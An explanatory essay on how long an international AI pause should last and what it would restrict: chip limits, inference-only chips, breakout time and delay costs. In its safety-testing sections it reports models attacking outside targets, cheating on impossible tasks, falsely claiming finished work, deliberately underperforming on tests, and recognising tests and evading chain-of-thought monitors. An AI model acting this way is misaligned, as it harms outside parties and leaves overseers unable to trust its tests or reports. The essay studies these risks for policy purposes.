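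The UK AI Security Institute then tested Astra in a related situation, using simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for instance by contributing malicious code to an unrelated software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so nobody knows whether it would do the same in a real situation. But a perfect result on one test had not ruled out similar behaviour in a slightly different setting.

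Automated researchers can't make progress on a problem until someone has noticed it, and Chen and colleagues list this first among the ways their approach could fail. They suggest training a model to forecast which new failures the next generation of AI will show, using the record of earlier generations. A pause would provide time for that work, but it would add no new generations to the record, so forecasts for superhuman systems would have to rely on data from existing ones.

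Harder failures will also take longer to test. Claude could try about 150 methods in two days because each one needed only half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on its own for a week, five researchers each testing one method at a time would need 30 weeks to test 150 methods, however fast they could think. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability. This supports a long pause, but it also suggests that a two-year pause would allow fewer rounds of experiments than its supporters hope.

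A large body of safety research could also be wrong without anyone noticing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Developers train models to produce research that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that humans miss. Many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They expect such errors to become harder to spot as tasks get more difficult.

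Even sound results can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share a hidden assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three safety tests would miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, but if they share a hidden assumption, the chance could be as high as 20%. Research by many copies of one model is especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same parameters and training.

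In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. With AI, the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the release of a misaligned superhuman system. A pause would give people time to repeat important experiments, have independent teams challenge the conclusions, and train AI systems on different data so they don't all make the same errors. These checks would catch some mistakes, but not those that every reviewer shares.

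### Telling whether a model is safe

Safety testers also have to allow for models that recognise tests, as Astra often did. Apollo Research, an outside group that had three days with a near-final version of Astra, found mentions of being tested in 41.1% of its samples at the extra-high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at extra-high. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

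A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a model can recognise a test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test. A misaligned one always passes if it recognises the test, and passes 20% of the time if it doesn't. If the model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 8%. If it recognises the test half the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 20%. Passing ten tests could still bring the chance below 1% if recognition were random from one test to the next. But a misaligned model that always recognises one kind of test will always pass it, so repeating that kind of test adds no evidence.

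When a model recognises that it is being tested, this can distort measurements of its abilities as well as its behaviour. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after the models worked out that a high score would keep them from being deployed.

Testers can partly get around this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. One expert told Fortune (2026) that these records were among the only ways investigators could piece together what happened in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's tests of Astra found the kind of decline that Pachocki described. Astra's monitorability was substantially lower, meaning that monitors are less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it mainly shows that Astra can do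 so, not that it tends to.

OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. However, it found these cases by judging the models' chains of thought, so a model that reveals less there could be flagged less often without behaving better. Other tests measured the models' actions. In simulated office work without special instructions, 3.4% of Astra's runs ended in harm such as unauthorised payments or leaked data, compared with 18.8% of Sol's. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

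OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The company is looking at monitors that use a model's internal activity and at training that keeps reasoning readable without teaching the model to hide things. It says there is real uncertainty about whether these approaches will work. Researchers can do all of this work on existing models, so a pause would not delay it. Testers could also spend years making tests more realistic for the same model, instead of having to test a new one every few months.

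### How long alignment might take

Nobody has a measured answer, and the published figures describe different things. Some are based on how much time politics might allow, such as Greenblatt's plans, which range from a few months of lead for one company to ten years under strong international cooperation. The supporter of a short pause in the 2025 exchange started from takeoff speed and arrived at about two years.

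Karnofsky thought information security alone could take years, and that alignment needed scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, so "even decades might or might not be enough". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes a similar view in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It argues that alignment is probably a hard technical problem and that people will find it hard to be confident in any solution. MIRI thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so it recommends that governments prepare for a long pause and shorten it if they can.

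| Source | Time | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2 to 9 months | Lead that one company could spend on safety |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1 to 3 years | Lead that the US government could secure |
| Supporter in the 2025 exchange | About 2 years | Extra time if takeoff would otherwise last months |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | 10 years | Safety work under strong international cooperation |
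| AI Futures Project | 10 years | Recommended delay of superintelligence, from 2030 to 2040 |
| Karnofsky | Possibly decades | Time to prepare, with no upper limit |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Possibly decades | Length of halt to prepare for |

One critic of the MIRI draft complained that it blurs "we need to halt for decades" with "we might need to", and accepted only the second claim. The critic added that besides time, researchers need computing power, money and capable AI systems to work with and experiment on. The draft would restrict AI research as well as training, which the critic thought would slow alignment research too. If so, the restrictions on research would make a longer halt necessary.

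Suppose alignment could take anywhere from one year to a hundred, with each doubling of the time equally likely. The chance that t years are enough is then ln t / ln 100, which gives 15% for two years, 35% for five and 50% for ten. If AI researchers tripled the pace of the whole field, ten years would produce thirty years of progress at the original pace, and the chance would rise to 74%. The range is invented, and the figures probably understate the value of a short pause because partial progress also lowers risk. But they suggest that the quality of AI research labour could matter as much as several extra years.

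In Karnofsky's ideal version, a pause would have no set length. It would end once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and a new one would begin before the risk stopped being negligible. He thought this sequence of pauses and small steps could plausibly last for decades. A government could follow this rule without forecasting how hard alignment is, but it would need tests that people can trust. If a model recognises half of its tests as tests, the government could end the pause too early because the results looked good, or extend it for years after the model had become safe.

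## When should a pause begin, and how much delay is it worth?

If a pause can last only a limited time, it should cover the months in which safety research achieves the most. People who want to wait expect those months to come when AI is near human level, able to do much of the safety work but not yet catastrophically dangerous. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, has considered several problems that a pause might give people time to solve. He guesses that a pause would help perhaps ten times as much once AI could contribute substantially to solving them. He would therefore prefer an international pause in two years to one now, but one now to none.

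If the factor of ten is right, waiting is better unless it makes a pause less than a tenth as likely. If the factor is only two, waiting is worse if it cuts the chance of a pause by more than half. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether governments would find it harder to stop later.

### Is it harder to stop at human level?

Dickens thinks a pause would be harder to get near human level, mainly because AI would then be so valuable that companies and their lobbyists would fight a pause much harder than they would today. Large sums are already at stake. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion days before it called for a slowdown or pause in June.

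He also expects a later pause to be harder to police, because one person in a garage with the latest model might by then be able to do AI research that once took a team of PhDs, and inspectors would find that much harder to catch. The risk is limited because that person wouldn't have enough chips to train a frontier model. But they could still discover a method that lets a group with a moderate number of chips train one.

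Dickens also distrusts decisions made at the last moment. A company about to build superintelligence would have to give up profits it was sure of to avoid a catastrophe that might not happen, and it would be tempted to conclude that the catastrophe was unlikely. He says this is more of a problem for a company pausing alone than for a coordinated pause. He adds that machines able to replace human labour would change society in ways nobody can predict, so a plan made beforehand might no longer work.

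On the other hand, Dickens says job losses might turn the public so strongly against AI that governments would find it easier to act. He hopes so, but doesn't think anyone should wait for it.

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, makes a similar case in *AI pause* (2026). She argues that nobody can stop AI development at a precisely chosen moment, and that it would continue while governments worked out how to halt it. She also argues that a first pause would create the machinery for a second and show people that pausing is possible. She therefore rejects the idea that the world has a fixed amount of "pausing credit" that an early pause would use up.

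Grace's readers disagreed about whether an early pause would make a later one easier. One thought it about equally likely to make it harder, because opponents could point out that the first pause had done little to reduce immediate risk. Another doubted that the Covid measures of 2020 had left countries better prepared for the next pandemic, since political opposition had also had time to organise. Several thought governments could move faster than Grace expected, because the United States had just restricted Anthropic's Fable model. One reader guessed that just telling the big American companies to stop would achieve 80% of what a proper pause would. But the restrictions on Fable seem to have affected its release, and a company can keep training models it isn't allowed to release.

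An agreement with China would take longer. One reader expected governments to set the start of a pause two years after they agreed on it. If they spent 2027 negotiating, the pause would begin around the start of 2030. Some company leaders expect AI R&D to be fully automated before then. Dickens concedes that by the time governments are ready, "as soon as possible" may already mean human level. The case for preparing now is much stronger than the case for halting now, because both camps need the preparations. The choice of date matters most for a government that could stop its own companies quickly.

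### A trigger instead of a date

Governments could also agree in advance on the evidence that would start a pause, much as Alaga and Schuett proposed for companies. In a 2023 debate about pausing, one alignment researcher preferred such a conditional pause to a fixed ban on models more powerful than GPT-4. The researcher suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A developer might have to stop once its model could do 80% of the subtasks this requires with 80% reliability. Companies could accept this rule more easily than a fixed ban because they would not have to give up anything they were already doing.

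The danger of a conditional pause is that the test triggers it too late. *Mitigating pause failures*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to plan for the shortest deadline when the deadline is uncertain. An early pause would also leave a margin for imperfect enforcement and unexpected breakthroughs in methods. A conditional pause can leave some of the same margin if governments set the threshold well below the dangerous level, but then it begins to resemble an early pause.

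A usable trigger would need tests that measure the most people could do with a model, including with good tools and many copies working together. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky noted that developers can make a finished model more capable without another expensive training run. A model that falls just short of the limit when tested might therefore exceed it six months later. The tests would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, since a company could automate its research with a model it never sold. And testers would have to rule out that the model had done badly on purpose.

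Governments would have to repeat the measurements often. Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's R&D to leading 26% in six months, so a government that had set a limit of 10% and checked once a year might have learned of the breach many months late.

A government choosing a capability threshold also needs to know how long it would take to get from that threshold to something dangerous. Even a good capability score doesn't measure this. Models two years and two months from danger might differ only slightly on a benchmark, especially if AI was speeding up the research.

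### Breakout time

In arms control, breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what the rules permit to a weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at one year or more by limiting how far it could enrich uranium, how much enriched uranium it could hold and how many centrifuges it could run. These limits determined how quickly Iran could make enough material for a bomb, and therefore how long other countries would have to respond.

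A proposal published in September 2026 applies this design to AI. It would cap capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to build dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks. The proposal's author would accept one year in practice, but asks for more because the estimates are so uncertain. If an estimate were three times too long, a three-year margin would shrink to one year, which still leaves time to act, while a one-year margin would shrink to four months.

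A higher limit shortens the breakout time because a violator starts closer to the dangerous level and has a better model to help with the remaining research. The table below assumes that a hypothetical violator needs 24 months to get from 40% to 60% of the way to danger, another 12 months to reach 80%, and 6 more to finish. It also assumes that inspectors need 9 months to discover and stop the project.

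| Permitted level | Breakout time | Time to spare | Time to spare if fewer chips make the violator half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the way | 42 months | 33 months | 75 months |
| 60% of the way | 18 months | 9 months | 27 months |
| 80% of the way | 6 months | None: 3 months too late | 3 months |

The model permitted at 80% might be harmless in itself, but inspectors would catch the violator too late. If the violator progressed half as fast, they would catch it just in time. A limit on chips can therefore partly make up for a higher limit on capability, and the proposal allows this trade-off.

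The limits would also have to change as methods improved. If someone published a technique that doubled the speed of research, the breakout time at the 60% level would fall from 18 months to 9, and inspectors would have no time to spare. Under the proposal, the authority could then lower the permitted level and order companies to delete their best models, or reduce the number of chips each company may hold. The Iran nuclear deal faced a similar problem, since more efficient centrifuges would have shortened the breakout time. It therefore limited Iran to first-generation centrifuges for enriching uranium and restricted research on better ones.

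The proposal's author thinks full self-improvement may be only one to two years away at the current pace, so meeting the target might already require deleting models, perhaps GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1. But nobody can delete models whose parameters are already public, and the author puts these only six to eight months behind the best private ones. A violator who started from the public models and worked at the leading companies' pace would therefore have a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, which is the one to two years plus the lag. Deleting every better model might not meet the target, in which case governments would have to make up the difference by restricting chips.

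A fast takeoff would be a serious problem for a pause at human level. If AI could go from human level to far superhuman within months, a violator who stole a human-level model might be able to move just as fast. If this normally takes four months and progress depends entirely on chips, a violator with a tenth as many chips would need 40 months. If progress depends mostly on ideas, the violator could need much less time. Stopping earlier would give inspectors more time but leave safety researchers with weaker AI to help them. The faster someone expects takeoff to be, the more they should worry about inspectors having too little time and researchers having too little help.

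### What a year of delay costs

A longer pause also delays any benefits of more advanced AI, including medical treatments that might save lives. The supporter of a short pause in the 2025 exchange weighed this harm against the risk of misaligned takeover, counting only people alive today. The supporter judged takeover about as bad as three fifths of them dying, so a 30% chance of takeover gives an expected loss equivalent to 18% of them dying. If a year's delay is as bad as 0.5% of them dying, it must remove at least 0.5/18, or 1/36, of the takeover risk to be worthwhile. The supporter rounded this to about a fortieth, which is less than one percentage point of the 30%.

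A year's delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of takeover by a proportion greater than c/(p × d), where c is the loss from the delay, p is the chance of takeover without it, and d is how bad takeover would be. Both c and d are measured as fractions of how bad it would be for everyone to die.

| Assumptions | Share of takeover risk that a year must remove |
|---|---|
| Supporter's figures (c = 0.5%, p = 30%, d = 0.6) | 1/36 |
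| A year costs 0.75% | 1/24 |
| A year costs 2.5% | 1/7 |
| Chance of takeover is 10% | 1/12 |
| Only extinction counts (d = 0.25) | 1/15 |
| A year costs 0.75%, takeover is 10% likely and only extinction counts | 3/10 |

With the supporter's figures, a two-year pause does harm equivalent to 1% of people dying. It prevents harm equivalent to 9% dying if it halves the takeover risk, and 6% if it removes only a third. With the figures in the last row, however, a two-year pause would have to remove 60% of the risk to be worthwhile, which is more than the supporter expects. People who think takeover is unlikely and usually survivable can therefore reasonably reject even a short pause.

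The harm from delay also limits how long a pause should last. In the earlier illustration, where each tenfold increase in safety work removed 30% of the remaining risk, a two-year pause left a takeover risk of about 15% and a ten-year pause about 11%. The eight additional years prevent harm equivalent to about 2% of people dying, but cause harm equivalent to 4% dying. Under these assumptions, the best length is about two and a half years. A ten-year pause makes more sense if alignment depends on discoveries that take many years, or if people not yet born also count.

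### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the most detailed work on this trade-off. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, people would live longer on average if superintelligence were launched now than if it were never launched, as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

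Waiting is a third option, because safety work can reduce the risk in the meantime. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40), m1 the yearly chance afterwards (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a reduction of 10% a year). Bostrom's formula for the best launch date is equivalent to launching as soon as the risk is no higher than (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

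With a reduction of 10% a year, that level is about 19%. This is a very high chance of killing everyone, but in the model another year of waiting would lower it by only about two percentage points, while about 2% of people who could have been saved would die. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these waiting times:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
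|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor nearly useless. The best wait usually gets longer if people care less about years in the distant future, and it gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

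Bostrom then assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have an AI that is ready to launch. In one version, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. With a starting risk of 80%, it is 6.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the point where they could launch superintelligence and then pause briefly.

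This supports pausing late, but mainly because Bostrom assumes that research will go so well at that stage. Existing trials of automated safety research don't show whether risk would fall by 70% a year or by 7%. Bostrom also models a version in which developers use test results to decide when to launch. Riskier systems fail the tests more often, so developers can launch safer systems early and hold back more dangerous ones. This works less well if dangerous systems can recognise the tests.

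His constant yearly death rate of 1/40 also probably overstates the harm of delay. It gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, less than a third of 1/40. Using 0.75% in his formula raises the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years, given a starting risk of 20% and a yearly reduction of 10%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but even at 1% a year the best wait would be almost nine years.

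The difference is also large for the supporter's estimates. If takeover is 30% likely and as bad as three fifths of people dying, and safety work keeps halving the risk every two years, Bostrom's death rate gives a best wait of about 3 years. The lower rate gives about 6.5 years, which is within the range of a five-to-ten-year pause. This is much longer than the two and a half years in the tenfold illustration because this case assumes that safety research never slows down.

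Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström mentions that he is 58, and in Bostrom's model older people should generally want superintelligence sooner than younger people, though Bostrom notes that they may also care about their grandchildren.

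An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), considers humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans. It weighs the risk of launching AI against the background risk of some other catastrophe while people wait. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. But if the background risk of extinction is, for example, 0.1% a year, and safety work again reduces a starting risk of 20% by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when the risk has fallen below 1%. So even if two people agree about every technical question, one who cares mainly about future generations could want a pause lasting decades, while one who counts only people alive today would want a pause of about ten years or less.

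## What would a five-to-ten-year pause forbid and allow?

Two governments could agree to pause AI for ten years and still disagree about what they had agreed to stop. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI improves because companies make better chips, use more of them for longer and find better algorithms. A rule that restricts only one of these lets progress continue through the others. Four recent designs restrict them in different combinations:

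- *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would hold back algorithms while the number of chips kept growing.
- The "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in a working paper in October 2026, would end production of chips that can train new frontier models.
- MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would cap the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence.
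- IFP's proposal of August 2026 would not halt anything outright. Once automated research became too risky, it would move staff and computing power to safer work.

### How much training would stop

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the most precise limits. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and official monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, or about 20 times the limit. The ban would also cover models well below the frontier. By MIRI's figures, it would prohibit repeating the training runs for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

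Today's frontier training runs are much further above the limit. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, five months would come to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1,300 times MIRI's limit.

But algorithms have improved, so a run of 10^24 FLOP now produces a better model than it did in 2022. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate has held since 2022, the largest legal run would produce a model as capable as one trained on 8 × 10^25 FLOP with GPT-4's methods. Companies could probably train new models somewhat better than GPT-4, but nothing close to Astra. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run must be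 to become dangerous. Governments could change the limit later.

The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each typically performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16 would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A university laboratory could therefore keep its own machines but could not quickly train a large model on them.

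Plan A would permit much larger gains. It is meant to prevent automated AI R&D from causing a rapid jump to superintelligence, and 80,000 Hours describes the result as progress at a "more historic pace". According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the deal would pause software progress from about 2030, while the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Models would therefore improve mainly because companies could train them on more chips.

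This is slower than the alternative, but computing power would still grow by a factor of 4.6 each year, or a hundredfold in three years. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the combined increase after three years would be 2,700-fold. Once AI reached expert level, the plan's stop of several years would begin, and new chips could be used to run more copies of existing models but not to train better ones. Plan A would allow every gain up to expert level and delay further gains until about 2040.

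Forethought says the plan would "pause" algorithmic progress, but one defender, in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, spoke only of significant attempts to slow it. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the same chips would achieve about 58 times as much after ten years.

The hardwired pause would stop companies from training frontier models by restricting the chips that make it possible. Three of the people who proposed it explained in Mint that factories would switch from making these chips to making inference-only chips, which are impractical for training frontier models. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would retire the old ones. No company could then train a successor to Astra at scale, whatever its methods, until efficiency had improved enormously.

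IFP's thresholds would apply to automated research rather than to training runs or chips. IFP suggests that regulators might define them by how fast the research improves AI or by which capabilities it develops, but it gives no numbers. Crossing a threshold would not necessarily make an activity illegal, since IFP would rely on incentives. It wants to avoid weekly or even daily leaps in AI like the one Claude Mythos made in hacking.

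In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo proposed a simpler American rule with a similar purpose, which would require companies to use 80% of their computing to serve customers and at most 20% for R&D. A company that now uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for R&D would have to cut that to 20,000. But if it tripled its total to 300,000 chips, it could use 60,000 for R&D again. Because the rule would limit the share of computing used for R&D and not the amount, it would slow research only until companies bought enough chips.

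### What makes a chip inference-only

In both training and inference, a chip multiplies the input by the model's parameters, layer after layer, until it produces an output. In training, the chip then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. This backward pass is why training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as inference.

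Training also needs much more communication between chips than inference does. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip has to share its results with every other before the next step can begin, and a model with a trillion parameters may need tens of thousands of chips working as one system. During inference, how fast a model writes an answer depends mostly on how quickly the chips can read its parameters from memory. Today's main AI chips do both jobs well, so a government that wants to allow only inference would need a different chip.

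Engineers could build one in several ways, some of which they could combine:

- They could build the parameters of one approved model into the circuits themselves. The chip could then run that model and no other.
- They could leave out, or block, operations that training needs and inference doesn't. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and another of the pause's authors, described this to Nautilus as the main idea.
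- They could make the chip reject any model that regulators had not approved.
- They could restrict communication between groups of chips, so that the groups could not train a large model together.

Chips with a model built in already exist, according to Mint, but few companies want them because a new model soon makes them obsolete. A pause would remove that drawback, but mistakes in the built-in models would be harder to fix. If researchers found that an approved model behaved dangerously in some situations, the chip's owner could add outside safeguards or stop using the chip, but could not retrain the model.

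Blocking operations leaves the chip more flexible but gives weaker protection. The backward pass in training uses largely the same kind of multiplication as inference, so a designer can't remove multiplication without making the chip useless for inference. The designer would have to restrict something else, such as the instructions the chip accepts or its ability to overwrite parameters. A government with skilled engineers and physical possession of the chip might get around the restriction. If the chip could then train at a tenth of its normal speed, a violator would need ten times as many chips, which would be much easier to notice but not impossible to obtain.

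Researchers can also train a model without a backward pass. They change the parameters slightly at random, run the model, and keep the changes that improve its answers. This wastes a lot of computing on large models, though it can work for small adjustments. A chip with fixed parameters would prevent it, as would one that rejected every altered model.

Limits on communication are promising because they could also work on existing chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on the data passing between chips separated training from inference. To see why with invented numbers, suppose the chips training a trillion-parameter model must exchange 2 bytes per parameter, or 2 trillion bytes, at each of 100,000 steps. The table counts only the time spent on these exchanges.

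| Speed of the connection | How often chips share results | Time spent sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion bytes a second | Every step | 23 days |
| 100 million bytes a second | Every step | 63 years |
| 100 million bytes a second | Every 500 steps | 46 days |

An answer to a user takes only a few thousand bytes, so the slower connection would hardly affect inference. However, the last row shows how a violator might get around the limit. Existing methods let groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before sharing results, with some loss of efficiency. Regulators could respond by keeping each group small. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and inference only 1 or 2, so a group with just enough memory to run a model would be too small to train one of the same size, though it could still train a smaller one.

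Inference-only chips could also help a violator train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers use the scores to adjust its parameters. If the attempts take nine tenths of the computing, a violator could run them on inference-only chips and need training-capable chips for only the remaining tenth. A chip that ran only approved models would block most of this, because each adjustment turns the model into a version regulators have not approved. But an approved model could still write large amounts of training data for another model, so even a well-designed inference-only chip would not make a small hidden stock of training-capable chips harmless.

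Holliday told Nautilus that recursive self-improvement through training would not be feasible on these chips. That is probably right for chips that run only a fixed or approved model. It is less certain for chips that can run any model but block only some operations, and the hardwired pause could allow either kind. Chips with built-in models are more secure, but they would commit society for years to models whose flaws people may discover only later.

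### What people could still do

Ordinary users would notice these restrictions less than companies would, because all four designs would leave existing models in use. In September 2026, after calls for a slowdown had sent chip shares down, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that a pause would not slow AI companies' growth much (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). He was talking about a much shorter period than ten years, and a decade without new models could affect their business very differently.

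Plan A's scenario has by far the largest economic growth. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades. The figure comes from the project's own economic model of its scenario, so it is an illustration, not an independently confirmed forecast. According to the footnote, output would grow even faster without the scenario's severe government limits on AI progress and robot production.

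Under the hardwired pause, businesses could use as many inference-only chips as factories could make. Companies whose models regulators had already approved would have no new competitors at the frontier, and the authors warned in Mint that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. A company that now spends heavily on its next model to keep its customers could raise its prices instead.

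The hardwired pause could hinder safety research. The experiments in which Claude reduced ten known failures each needed only half an hour on one chip, but they involved training. Without training-capable chips, researchers could study models but not change them. The proposed solution is to set up "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use these chips for declared, transparent work. If the main purpose of a pause is to make progress on alignment, these preserves would be essential, and they would need to be large enough for tests on frontier models as well as small ones.

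MIRI's size limit would hardly affect experiments like Claude's. Half an hour on one H100 uses about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, so 14,000 such experiments would together use about 10^22 FLOP. Work on large models would be much harder. The draft would allow specialised AI, such as systems for self-driving cars, and existing applications that are safe. Society would lose most of the benefits of new general-purpose models for as long as the halt lasted.

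Plan A would help safety researchers the most, because they would have expert-level AI to work with for several years before superintelligence. The treaty would still advance research on aligning and controlling AI, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. But it would also let companies build expert-level systems before anyone knew how to make them safe, which is the risk MIRI's design is meant to avoid.

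IFP would encourage wider use of AI, not just allow it. Companies could move chips and staff from risky research to serving customers, building specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or working on alignment or defences against AI-assisted attacks. IFP does not specify how much should go to each, so without further rules companies would probably put most of these resources into serving customers.

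### Restrictions on research

MIRI's most controversial proposal is to ban some kinds of AI research, because training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. Governments might be able to monitor every large data centre, but MIRI doubts they could monitor every consumer computer and thinks it would be wrong to try.

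Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. At the average rate of progress, the same reduction would have taken nearly two years. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that limits on chips would not matter.

The ban would cover research that advances frontier AI or could help people evade the agreement's checks. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. In training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. If inspectors found a new method, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

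This list could obstruct the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. A new way of training a model to be honest is also a new training method, and it might make the model more capable. Researchers could try it on a small model, but they would need a regulator's approval to test it in the monitored range. A slow or overcautious regulator could delay alignment research by years. MIRI wants the ban to be as narrow as possible, but even experts would struggle to decide which ideas help only with safety.

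Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to information. Companies would publish the training methods, model designs and alignment techniques used at their frontier training centres, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Each government could then see what the other's companies were doing.

A reader of the plan objected that AI research speeds up through publication. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The reader wanted governments to let only vetted researchers see important advances, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of the plan's authors agreed that secrecy would have some benefits, but thought the public would find it harder to judge whether systems were safe. The author was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to adopt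 them and could limit the harm.

Another participant pointed out that, under the reader's alternative, if scientists found a way to build superintelligence on very few chips, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. The deal would then last only if each government feared misalignment too much to run such a system even when nobody could catch it. The reader conceded that secrecy would mainly delay the danger. But publishing the method would be worse, because any group with a few chips could then try to build superintelligence.

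How much research a pause would need to restrict depends on where efficiency gains come from. A participant in the same discussion claimed, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Suppose this means that, with a shortage of chips, the threefold gain now made in one year would take ten. The yearly gain would then be about 12%, and a run that needs 100,000 chips today would still need about 33,000 after a decade. A pause could then last that long without a research ban. If efficiency kept tripling every year, no limit on chips alone would last a decade.

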